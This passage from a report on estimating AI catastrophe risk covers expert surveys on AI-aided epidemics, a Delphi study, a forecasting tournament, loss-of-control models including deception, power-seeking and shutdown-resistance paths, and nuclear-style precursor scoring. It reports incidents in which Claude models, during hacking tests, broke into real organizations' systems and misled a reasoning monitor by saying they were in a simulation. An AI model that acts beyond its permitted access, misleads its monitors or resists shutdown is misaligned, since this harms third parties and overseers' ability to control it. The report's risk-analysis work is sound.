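Williams and colleagues asked experts a broader question, without first showing them a model's answer. The experts estimated the probability that people would deliberately or accidentally cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that probability would change under various conditions. The table gives the median expert's answers.

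| Condition | Annual probability |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards, AI companies would prevent users from getting around a model's restrictions, and a law would require suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the package also included closed models, whose files outsiders cannot download. The median expert expected these measures to remove about nine tenths of the increase. That opinion assumes the safeguards work as intended, and nobody has tested it.

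Respondents were estimating the risk in a world where AI does well on a written test, not the effect of the score alone. An AI system that outperforms virologists could probably also help trained biologists, who matter most in Righetti's baseline. This could explain why a good score raised the estimate more than giving half of all non-experts the ability to make a virus, though the difference between the two medians is small enough to be chance.

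The superforecasters' results were similar to the experts'. The two groups had been further apart in a 2022 tournament, where superforecasters generally gave lower figures for biological catastrophes, according to Williams in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) converts the tournament forecasts up to 2030 into annual risks of an engineered pathogen killing more than 1% of the world's population, which are 0.04% for superforecasters and 0.18% for experts. The tournament had only 14 experts and a far higher threshold, about 80 million deaths, so the later agreement doesn't show that the groups have resolved their differences.

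### A laboratory trial changes some minds

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested the laboratory step directly. They gave 153 people with little experience eight weeks in a laboratory to complete tasks modeled on making a virus. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the best AI models of mid-2025, without some of their usual safeguards. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it.

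The trial found no significant benefit, but nine successes are too few to rule one out. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. At the upper end, 17% of the AI group would have succeeded, about 11 points more than the internet group. That gain would match the size of the one in Righetti's first threshold. People with AI got further on nearly every intermediate step. The trial used simpler tasks than Righetti's threshold requires, and developers have since released much better models.

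Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 forecasters before and after they learned the results. The median forecaster had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to succeed. Among the 65 who answered both times, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. If a future trial found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without, the median estimate would be 0.7%.

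The first of these surveys also gives a reason to distrust conditional estimates. OpenAI's o3 model matched the virologists on the written test by April 2025, years before most respondents in the earlier study expected it. The experts in that study had estimated a 1.5% risk if this happened, yet the median in the new survey, which began no earlier than August 2025, was still 0.3%. The two samples differ, and some forecasters may have assumed that safeguards would lower the risk, but the earlier answers poorly predicted what a similar panel would believe once the condition was met.

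The answers behind the 0.3% median also varied widely. In the first survey, the middle half ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200.

### How much do the studies confirm each other?

Righetti compares his baseline of 0.15% with the survey's 0.3% and says he did not know the survey's figure when he made his own. The two estimates are close but not independent. Righetti coauthored the survey, used its answers for several parameters, and was a senior author of the laboratory trial. The Forecasting Research Institute helped run his review and recommended the five superforecasters because of their answers in the earlier survey, so at least those five people contributed to both studies.

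The estimates also cover different events, since the survey includes accidents and attacks by states and organized groups, which Righetti leaves out. Their different death thresholds hardly matter, because he expects about 95% of the epidemics he counts to kill more than 100,000 people. If both figures were right, lone attackers would account for half the risk from human-caused epidemics. The two studies therefore disagree if laboratory accidents are a greater danger than lone attackers, even though their totals suggest agreement.

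We can't tell from the historical record whether the frequency is closer to 0.3% or 1.5% a year. The chance of going 50 years without a human-caused epidemic on this scale is 86% at the lower frequency and 47% at the higher one. The record is also disputed, because some specialists suspect that the 1977 influenza pandemic had a human cause.

The estimates agree on the direction and rough size of AI's effect, and their shared origins only partly explain this. Righetti's model gives a sevenfold increase, and his reviewers' medians give a sixfold one. The survey, which did not use his model, gives a fourfold or fivefold increase. The later survey gives a little over a twofold increase for a smaller improvement in novices' skills. A panel with different organizers, whose members had not read Righetti's figures or taken part in the earlier surveys, would be a much better check on the baseline.

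## What have panels found about loss of control and about AI risk as a whole?

The panels on cyberattacks and epidemics could work from a list of the steps an attacker would have to take. There is no agreed list of the steps that would lead to people losing control of an AI system, and a survey of AI risk as a whole would need dozens of such lists. The broadest panels have therefore asked experts directly how likely the outcome is.

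### 272 experts and 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study with 272 experts from 37 countries. The experts answered online in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 finished all three. The study covered 24 risks, from toxic content and loss of privacy to AI-enabled weapons and AI systems that pursue their own goals.

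For each risk in their own field, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to September 2030. They did this once assuming business as usual and once assuming that governments and organizations make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risk. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilizational-scale damage to something that has no price, such as democracy.

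Under business as usual, the mean probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With mitigations, it was at least 5% for all 24 and stayed above 10% for five, including two that are not in the table: environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%).

| Risk | Business as usual (95% confidence interval) | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9% to 26.4%) | 12% |
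| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1% to 27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% (12.1% to 24.8%) | 11% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0% to 21.6%) | 7% |

Misalignment is the category closest to loss of control, though "dangerous capabilities" also includes harm from AI systems that act against human goals. The confidence intervals show only how much the mean might change with a different sample of similar experts, unlike the pipe-break panel's ranges, which were for the risk itself.

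The sample probably overrepresents worried experts. Some experts nominated themselves, and each rated only the risks they specialize in, which Saeri and colleagues acknowledge may be the ones that concern them most. The panel also overlaps with the groups in earlier sections. Many of the paper's coauthors served as panelists, and the coauthors include Murray of SaferAI and Jackson and Raman of the Berkeley group.

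### Why 10% in five years is not a frequency

The first section's formula converts 10% in five years to a frequency of about 0.021 a year, or one catastrophe every 47 years. The 21.5% for dangerous capabilities becomes 0.048 a year, or one every 21 years. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's public summary, says that most risk-governance frameworks would treat 10% in five years as intolerable. The paper rightly warns that its values "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

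A frequency measures how often an event occurs. Pipe breaks and epidemics are events, but rising inequality is a gradual change that doesn't happen at a particular moment. Competitive dynamics, meaning a race between developers, is a cause of other harms on the list. If a rushed and poorly tested AI system helped someone start an epidemic, that epidemic could count under competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks.

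Because the risks overlap, their probabilities can't be added up. If the 18 risks were independent, with a 10% chance each, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85%. If they were all descriptions of the same catastrophe, the chance might be no higher than the largest single figure, 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for this probability and caution readers against inferring it.

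The threshold for a catastrophe is also far lower in money than in lives. It is $100 billion in damage or more than a million deaths, but $100 billion corresponds to only about 12,000 deaths at the value Righetti put on a life in the bioterrorism model. Cybercrime would add enough damage to reach the monetary threshold if it rose by a fifth for one year, based on GovAI's estimate of current damage. When experts gave weapons and cyberattacks a 21% chance of causing a catastrophe, some may therefore have been thinking of costly cybercrime and others of an epidemic.

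Each figure is an average of beliefs, so panels with very different answers can have the same average. The mean is 10% whether ten experts all answer 10% or nine answer 1% and one answers 91%. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, especially for risks with no history, such as misalignment.

Finally, no model links the experts' answers to specific causes. With a reactor's PRA, engineers who install a better pump can change one number and recalculate. Here, the experts may have imagined different routes to catastrophe and different mitigations, because the researchers deliberately kept the description short. The fall from 21.5% to 12% therefore can't be credited to any particular safeguard. It does show that the experts expected mitigation to help, as severity scores fell for all 24 risks. The ranking of the risks is weaker evidence,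 because the five highest scores are between 3.44 and 3.49 on a five-point scale.

### The 2022 tournament

An earlier exercise produced far lower figures. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various risks made forecasts, debated them in teams and revised them. Hadshar and the institute give the median forecasts for AI. A catastrophe here means that AI kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period.

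| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

These forecasts are compatible with the Delphi study. The tournament asked about the death of 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people. That threshold is 800 times the Delphi study's threshold for deaths, and no financial loss could meet it. The tournament's figures are also medians, while the Delphi figures are means. The forecasts are now dated, since participants stopped updating them a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

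The experts' median for a catastrophe by 2030 was 35 times the superforecasters', and their median for one by 2100 was nearly six times as high. To test whether this was because the experts expected powerful AI sooner, the organizers later asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AI that can cheaply replace human labor) had arrived by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The ratio between the groups fell only from about nine to six, which suggests that most of the disagreement was about what such AI would do rather than when it would arrive. This conclusion is tentative because only 23 experts answered the conditional question and its definition of extinction was slightly different.

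The teams' written arguments support the same conclusion. Skeptics thought that killing people in remote places would be extremely hard, that people would defend themselves, and that nobody would hand critical systems to a risky AI. Others replied that companies and governments would do so because it was efficient, that an AI system might act first to avoid being shut down, and that it might need to succeed only once.

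Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 today, so the organizers rewarded participants for predicting what the other forecasters would say. The participants who did this best gave lower estimates of the risk. Among the top fifth of the AI experts, the median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 was 3%, compared with 12% among all the AI experts. But the top fifth was only five people, and skill at predicting other people's opinions may have little to do with skill at forecasting the next 75 years.

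### Models of loss of control

Researchers have also tried to break loss of control into steps. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did so in 2021 with a chain of premises, four of which Hadshar lists with their probabilities:

- By 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, act on their plans and understand their own situation (65%).
- There are strong incentives to build and deploy them (80%).
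- It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but are still attractive to deploy (40%).
- Some deployed systems do seek power in ways that cause very large harm, such as more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).

Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, and their product is about 14%. Further steps, on whether the harm becomes permanent for all of humanity, reduce this to about 5%. The chain works like one path through an event tree, except that no failure records exist for any of the branches. Small changes in judgment change the result substantially. Adding 10 percentage points to each of the four figures raises the 14% to 25%, and subtracting 10 points lowers it to 6%.

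A single chain also leaves out other routes to the same outcome. Sam Clarke and colleagues therefore mapped the whole debate in 2022, linking the hypotheses researchers disagree on so that someone could later add probabilities. Such a map helps two people see where they disagree, even if neither trusts the other's probabilities.

A preprint from June 2026 goes furthest in copying the engineers. It uses a bow-tie diagram, which has the unwanted event in the middle, a fault tree of causes on the left and an event tree of consequences on the right. The event is loss of control by 2070. The model includes six threats, among them deception, power-seeking and resistance to shutdown, and puts two or three barriers between each threat and the event. For deception, the calculation is

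0.2 (the threat arises) × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.45 (all three barriers fail) = 0.027.

The six paths add up to about 12.4%. A Monte Carlo simulation gives a median of 12.8%, with a 90% range from 11.3% to 14.4%.

The modeler based these inputs on a reading of published work, not on a panel's estimates. According to the notes, the numbers for many barriers do not appear in any source. Some of the sources are themselves estimates of the overall risk from AI, so it is not surprising that the result agrees with expert opinion.

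Adding the paths' probabilities is strictly valid only if no two paths can occur together, but the error would be small if the six paths were independent, since their combined probability would be 11.8%. Dependence between paths or barriers could change the total much more. Deception, power-seeking and resistance to shutdown may be three descriptions of one AI system's behavior, and if all six paths were the same event, the total could be as low as 2.7%, the probability of the most likely path. Dependence between barriers would instead raise the total. A system able to defeat one barrier could probably defeat the next, and if the barriers on each path always failed together, the sum would be about 38%. The same inputs could therefore give a total anywhere from roughly 3% to 38%. The published range is narrow mainly because the simulation draws every input independently, which lets errors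 cancel.

On the right-hand side, the preprint makes a plainer mistake by reporting 1.85 out of 10 as the expected severity if control is lost, when its formula has already multiplied the severity by the 12.8% chance of losing control. It concludes that mitigation works in most scenarios. Without that factor of 12.8%, the same inputs give a severity of about 14, which exceeds the ten-point scale because the model also adds up six overlapping consequences.

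Given these difficulties, several groups have set probabilities aside. SaferAI's researchers now say they are taking a more qualitative approach to loss of control. Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) concentrates on one route, in which companies use AI systems to automate their own AI research. Safety engineers also have System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method that treats accidents as failures of control. Analysts diagram who controls what and what feedback each controller receives, then ask how each command could be wrong, late or missing. This can reveal, for example, that nobody would notice an AI system disabling its own monitor, and it doesn't require an estimate of how often that would happen.

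### How engineers score near misses

Another way to learn about an accident that has not happened is to study events that progressed partway toward one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes tracking such warning signs with methods from intelligence agencies. Nuclear regulators have gone further by quantifying them.

In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Eighteen months later, the same kind of failure started the loss of cooling water at Three Mile Island. In 1978, the Lewis review group had recommended that the NRC analyze such precursors as they occurred, and the agency started its Accident Sequence Precursor Program in 1979.

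The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains the scoring. In the plant's risk model, analysts set the failure probability to 1 for everything that failed and leave the remaining equipment at its usual failure probabilities. If an accident sequence had begun, the score is the probability that it would have led to reactor core damage. If equipment was out of order but no accident sequence had begun, the score is the increase in the probability of core damage over the time the equipment was unavailable. An event with a score of at least one in a million is a precursor, and one with a score of at least one in a thousand is a significant precursor.

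In the invented reactor from the first section, a pipe break with both pumps working scores 0.0011, the chance that emergency cooling would have failed. That makes it a significant precursor even though nothing else went wrong. If pump A had also been broken, the score would be about 0.011. If pump A had been broken for a month but the pipe had held, the score would be about 0.8 in a million, just too low to count as a precursor.

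The highest score for an event that did not damage the core is 0.4, for a 1975 fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama. An engineer checking for air leaks with a candle set fire to cables that controlled safety systems. A 1978 instrument failure at Rancho Seco in California scored 0.3. The most recent significant precursor on the NRC's list dates from 2002.

An analyst can estimate how often core damage would occur by adding up the scores and dividing by the years of reactor operation. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, reports that the first study found 169 precursors from 1969 to 1979 and estimated 2.3 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years, about 40 times the *Reactor Safety Study*'s figure. The estimate for 1980 and 1981 fell to one case in about 6,000 reactor-years. Sattison attributes the drop to more reliable and better protected plants.

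Near misses thus gave regulators evidence in a range where the record of actual meltdowns provided almost none. This evidence is weakened by the fact that a few events dominate the total. Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco alone, spread over roughly 400 reactor-years, would give a rate of about one in 570 per reactor-year. Sattison also warns against reading long-term trends into the reports, because the selection rules and risk models kept changing.

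### Could AI incidents have scores?

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four events that resemble precursors. During tests of their hacking ability, Claude models broke into real organizations' systems. According to the test instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

One can examine these incidents barrier by barrier, as a reactor analyst would. The isolation from the internet failed. The safeguards in Anthropic's released products were absent, as is usual in such tests. Anthropic later found that its newer live monitors would reliably have caught the behavior. A separate monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after the fact would have missed the most serious case, because the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation misled the monitor too.

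AI researchers can rerun an incident hundreds of times, an advantage over reactor engineers, who cannot do that with a fire. Anthropic reran its models from points within the incidents. One model had stopped its attack once it realized that its surroundings were real, but it carried on in most reruns, so the good outcome was partly luck. In a simulated version of the most serious incident, the model involved took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. An analyst could use rates like these as branch probabilities in an event tree. They may not hold outside the laboratory, since the newer models took the harmful action only after stating that the environment was simulated.

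The rest of the tree is missing. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no attempt to hide anything and no coordination between models, so several more things would have had to go wrong before people lost control. Suppose three further steps were necessary. An analyst who gives each step a 10% chance would score the incident at one in 1,000, a significant precursor by the NRC's standard, while one who gives each a 1% chance would score it at one in a million, barely a precursor. There are no failure records to show which estimate is closer.

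The analysts would also have to agree on what went wrong, which is harder than agreeing on whether a pump in a nuclear plant started. In July 2026, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models believed they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased toward that belief and that they had acted recklessly. The chance that a model would go further depends heavily on which account is right.

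Analysts can start with an incomplete risk model. According to Sattison, the first precursor analysts had only crude event trees for two general types of reactor and four initiating events. They could still estimate how often safety functions failed, because American law required plants to report such failures, inspectors worked on site, and the penalties for not reporting were severe. AI companies, by contrast, mostly decide for themselves what to look for. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) could only encourage other developers to conduct similar reviews.

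A company can miss incidents even when it searches carefully. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 records of test runs and found three incidents. The company discovered a fourth while gathering records for METR, an outside evaluation group that is investigating the incidents. It then searched 481 million records and found no others as serious. The four incidents comprised seven runs, but seven in 481 million is not a useful failure rate. To calculate one, an analyst would need to know how many of those runs gave a model a real opportunity to do harm.

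## How can a panel's estimates be tested, and can language models replace the panel?

The members of a group can agree with each other and still be wrong. In SaferAI's pilot study on malware, the members of each group agreed almost perfectly on the hardest task, but the two groups' answers were more than 30 percentage points apart, so at least one group was wrong.

Experts often agree for reasons unrelated to the truth, such as reading the same papers or moving toward the average after seeing one another's answers. Analysts can't directly check their estimates of how often an unprecedented catastrophe occurs, because there is no record of past events to compare them with. Analysts can still test the experts on questions with answers that can be checked, and test parts of the risk model.

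### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

Roger Cooke's classical model tests experts on seed questions, whose answers the analysts already know or will soon learn. For each question, an expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. If the expert judges uncertainty well, about 5% of the true values will fall below the 5th percentile, 45% between the 5th and 50th, 45% between the 50th and 95th, and 5% above the 95th.

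Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, explain how analysts turn an expert's record into a weight. Let p1 to p4 be the expected shares (0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05) and s1 to s4 the actual ones. With M seed questions, the analyst calculates

D = 2M × [s1 ln(s1/p1) + s2 ln(s2/p2) + s3 ln(s3/p3) + s4 ln(s4/p4)].

D is zero if the record matches the expected shares and grows as the two diverge. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a D at least this large by chance. Analysts approximate this probability using a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

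Experts could get a good calibration score by giving ranges too wide to be useful, so analysts also score informativeness, which is how concentrated an expert's distribution is compared with a flat one. If r1 to r4 are the shares of the scale that the four intervals cover, the score for one question is p1 ln(p1/r1) + … + p4 ln(p4/r4), and analysts average it over all the seed questions. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. Analysts can also set a cutoff and give no weight to anyone whose calibration score is below it.

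Suppose two experts answer ten seed questions about percentages. Expert A answers 30%, 50% and 70% to every question, and expert B answers 40%, 50% and 60%.

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| True values in each of the four intervals | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| D | 0.89 | 15.0 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.002 |
| Informativeness | 0.55 | 1.15 |
| Product | 0.46 | 0.002 |
| Weight | 99.5% | 0.5% |

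B's answers are twice as informative, but B's 90% ranges missed six of the ten true values, while A's missed only two. If A then puts the chance that an attack succeeds at 20% and B puts it at 60%, weighting them equally gives 40% and weighting them by performance gives about 20%.

Ten questions are too few to distinguish small differences in calibration. If B had missed four values instead of six, with three in each of the middle intervals, B's calibration score would be 0.10 and B's weight about 20%. That score is above the common cutoff of 0.05, although a perfectly calibrated expert would miss four or more values in only about one of every 80 sets of ten questions. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 seed questions and warn against reading much into small differences between scores.

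### Does weighting improve the answers?

Most experts do badly on such tests. In Hanea and Nane's plot of 322 experts from studies before 2006, 73% scored below 0.05. In a medical study, *Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients* (2024), nine participants answered 14 seed questions and estimated how likely various elderly patients were to die within 30 days. Only two, both surgical residents, scored above 0.05. They received 93% of the weight, which lowered the combined estimate for every patient. SaferAI's ransomware panel also had nine members, so weighting could have made its result depend mostly on two people as well.

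The weights are useful only if they improve answers to questions the analysts did not use to set them. Colson and Cooke tested this on 33 studies from 2006 to 2015 in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017). They set the weights with 80% of each study's seed questions, scored the combined answers on the other 20%, and averaged the results over every such split. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this strong would occur about one time in 1,000.

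Cooke invented the method, and the measure of success is the same product of calibration and informativeness that determines the weights. By that measure, the weighted answers scored higher than equally weighted ones because they were about twice as informative. Their calibration scores on the held-back questions were only about three quarters of those for equal weights. Accepting lower calibration for more informative answers may suit many decisions, but it is a poor choice for catastrophes, because a distribution that is too narrow leaves out the high values that contribute most of the expected harm.

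Earlier tests had given conflicting results. As Colson and Cooke recount, Robert Clemen found that performance weights did better in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage in a set of 28 studies but none in a later set of 40. Clemen, Lin and Cheng all removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and scored the combined answer to the missing question.

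Colson and Cooke object that removing one question at a time biases the test against weighting. Suppose one expert says a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads, another says 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. The experts deserve equal weight, which gives a combined forecast of 50%. If the analyst removes one of the tails, the first expert looks four times as credible as the second, and the combined chance of tails drops to 32%. The analyst then scores this forecast against the removed toss, which was a tail. Removing a head causes the opposite error. The objection is convincing. A separate analysis with a simpler measure also favored weighting, with the weighted middle estimate closer to the truth than the equally weighted one in 74% of comparisons.

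Still, nobody can be sure in advance that a particular panel will benefit. In four of the 33 studies, performance weights did worse on average no matter what share of the seed questions the researchers used to set them. The method tended to work best when the panel included at least one very well calibrated person.

In 18 of the 33 studies, combining the experts' answers by averaging their percentiles produced distributions that failed the calibration test at the 5% level, mostly because they were too narrow. The NRC's pipe-break table uses the geometric mean, which is the same kind of average taken on a logarithmic scale, so its ranges may also be too narrow.

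### Seed questions for AI risk

Murray and colleagues describe no seed questions for the ransomware panel, and their simulation draws on each expert equally often. The studies of computer worms and biological attacks included superforecasters. Colson and Cooke regard selecting such people as an extreme form of performance weighting, because the project that identified them in effect gave no weight to 98% of its participants. But superforecasters earned their records mostly by forecasting current events, and nobody had tested the domain experts on those panels in the same way.

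Organizers could test experts on predictions from their own field that will come true or fail soon after the panel meets, the kind of question Hanea and Nane prefer. A cyber panel could predict next quarter's recorded ransom payments or a new AI system's score on a benchmark. A biology panel could predict the result of a laboratory trial before its publication, as the 77 forecasters in the earlier section did. Their median forecast for the novices with AI was far too high. After collecting a dozen such results, organizers could weight each expert's estimate of epidemic risk by the accuracy of that expert's predictions.

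It's less clear that this accuracy would carry over to other kinds of task. The classical model relies on the assumption that it does, but Hanea and Nane see no reason to expect it. They cite two studies in which experts who were better at estimating single quantities tended to be worse at estimating how quantities depend on one another, and a model of AI risk needs both kinds of estimate.

Seed questions can show whether an expert's ranges are wide enough, but not whether the expert knows how many people would try to start an epidemic if AI made it easier. Perhaps nobody knows that, so a well-calibrated expert should give a very wide range. For unprecedented events, seed questions may therefore help mainly by reducing the influence of overconfident experts.

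### Testing the model in parts

Researchers cannot check models of AI catastrophe risk against past events the way insurers check flood models against records of floods. Jackson and colleagues explain that the catastrophes have not occurred, near misses are poorly documented, and the models are meant to help people act before there are enough disasters to count. The 22 experts at the workshop behind the paper did not settle what standard of proof should apply instead.

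A few years of observation provide little evidence about the rate of even a moderately rare event. In the illustration based on past computer worms, the chance of a $10 billion attack was 4% a year without a certain AI capability and 11% with it. The chance of five years without such an attack is 82% at the lower rate and 56% at the higher one. Someone who initially considered the two rates equally likely would, after five years without an attack, give the lower rate only a 59% chance of being correct.

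Backtesting, or running a model on past years and comparing its results with the record, is more practical for common attacks. SaferAI did something similar when it compared its ransom estimate with recorded payments. Jackson and colleagues point out that sources differ widely on damage and that databases of software flaws usually do not record whether AI helped an attacker. If a model's estimate were too low, an analyst could not tell whether the error was in the baseline or in the effect of AI. The baseline will also become harder to observe as criminals adopt AI, and controlled trials may eventually be the only way to learn what attackers could do without it.

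Such trials can also test a single step of a model. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing a trial's result with the model's estimate before using the result to update the model. A result that analysts have already used to set an estimate cannot test that estimate. A laboratory trial could check one of the six parameters in Righetti's bioterrorism model this way, but it would not show how many people want to cause an epidemic.

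Sensitivity analysis identifies which untested inputs matter most by changing each one and observing how much the result moves. In the invented ransomware example, the chance of gaining an administrator's rights could be at most two and a half times the estimate, but the number of criminal groups has no such limit. If there are ten times as many groups as estimated, the harm is also ten times the estimate, so analysts would do better to spend their time counting groups.

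When several inputs change together, analysts can divide the total effect among them with Shapley values, which average each input's contribution over every order in which the inputs could change. Suppose AI raises the number of groups from 10 to 20 and the attacks per group from 10 to 15, so that attacks increase from 100 to 300. The increase in groups adds 100 attacks if it comes first and 150 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 125. The increase in attacks per group accounts for the remaining 75. Jackson and colleagues propose checking whether the ranking of inputs stays the same when different experts supply the numbers. A stable ranking shows that a model is consistent, but the model could still lack an important factor.

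Comparing models built by different teams can reveal a missing factor. Weather forecasters also average their models, weighting each by how well it has predicted the weather. AI risk modelers have no record from which to calculate such weights, so agreement among their models is open to the same doubt as agreement among experts. The teams are also not very independent. The workshop paper's coauthors include designers of all three modeling methods described earlier: SaferAI's, the Berkeley group's and the one by Wisakanto and colleagues.

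### Language models as panelists

A language-model panel is a set of AI model instances, often with expert personas, that answers elicitation questions in place of people. Its main attraction is speed. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) estimate in *Scalable Delphi* that a three-round Delphi study with people usually takes three to four months. SaferAI needed thousands of estimates for its nine cyber scenarios, far more than its human panel could have supplied.

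SaferAI compared estimates from people and a language model for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. Murray and colleagues found that the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Both panels started from the same baseline figures, which makes the agreement less impressive.

For quantities, such as the number of criminal groups, the model's estimates were up to 70% lower than the human ones. The calculation multiplies these estimates together, so if the model's figures for the number of groups, the attacks per group and the damage per attack were all 70% lower, the total would be 37 times lower. In the full calculation, the human answers sometimes gave an increase in damage more than ten times as large as the model's did. Most of the study's results are based on the model's estimates, and Murray and colleagues conclude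 that these results may be systematically too low.

The model's personas also differed less from one another than the human experts did, and they expressed less uncertainty, especially about more capable AI. Some of their estimates fell as the benchmark tasks became harder. They should not have fallen, because the question described an AI system that could solve all the easier tasks as well. The personas may have responded to how closely each task resembled the attack, or the researchers may have ranked the tasks wrongly. The human experts' estimates rose more steadily, but the experts saw all the tasks at once, which may have encouraged them to give higher estimates for harder tasks.

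### Scalable Delphi

Lorenz and Fritz tested language-model panels more thoroughly. (Fritz also coauthored SaferAI's nine-scenario study.) In their procedure, five personas give estimates with reasons, another instance of the model summarizes the arguments without saying which persona made them, and the personas answer again.

The researchers first tested the panels on quantities with known values. They gave a panel the success rates of all but one of a set of AI systems on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked it to estimate the missing rate. On three benchmarks, panels running on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were wrong by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other systems. When the researchers concealed the names of the systems and benchmarks, the predictions became nearly worthless, so the estimates had evidently depended on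 prior knowledge of the systems.

These are effectively seed questions, and rather easy ones, because the scores of similar systems reveal a lot about the missing score. On one benchmark, the error was largest when the missing system was better than all those the panel had seen. Estimating the risk from future AI requires this kind of extrapolation. The personas' ranges also contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

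The researchers then repeated three studies that had used human experts. On the pilot's malware question, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from Group A's by 5 percentage points on average, while the two human groups differed by 16.6 points, though agreement with Group A doesn't show that Group A's estimates were right.

On the ransomware questions, both models again came close to the human experts' probabilities but diverged from their estimates of the number of attackers and attacks, which, unlike probabilities, have no natural upper limit. Claude Opus 4.1 predicted larger increases than the human experts for the most capable AI, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 had predicted smaller ones in SaferAI's study. An analyst's choice of model and instructions can therefore determine whether the estimates are higher or lower than the human ones.

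The third study was about how much melting ice sheets will raise sea level. For 2050 under strong warming, both models' medians were about 65 millimeters, roughly half the human experts' 120. For 2300, the two models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6.

Language models have a clear advantage when analysts want to revise a question and ask it again. Both panels' estimates of ransom size were below the baseline, and their written reasoning showed why. The briefing listed a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. Most of the personas had multiplied the two, although the question concerned only victims who pay. After the researchers clarified the wording, GPT-5.1's answers were within 6% of the human median. Reconvening a human panel to fix one ambiguous question would have taken weeks. However, the researchers found the problem by comparing the answers with those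 of a human panel, and most studies would not have a human panel for comparison. Rewording questions only when the answers look wrong also makes the two kinds of panel agree more than they otherwise would.

### Good forecasters, similar errors

Language models have a better record at forecasting events whose outcomes later become known. Lorenz and Fritz cite two studies from 2024 in which the models approached the accuracy of human crowds. The models could look up information in one study, and the researchers combined the forecasts of several models in the other.

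The objection that language models are worse than people at judging probabilities in general is therefore weak, because whether they can estimate the risk of a catastrophe is a separate question. Lorenz and Fritz distinguish forecasts, which events eventually confirm or refute, from rates under stated assumptions, such as how often criminals with a certain AI system would succeed against a certain kind of company. Nobody will observe such a rate directly. A good forecasting record, like a good record on seed questions, does not show that a person or an AI can estimate these rates well.

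A language-model panel also contains fewer independent opinions than it appears to. If the errors of n panelists are equally large and each pair has a correlation of ρ, their average is as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent panelists. Nine people whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 are worth about 2.6 independent people. Five personas with a correlation of 0.9 are worth about 1.1.

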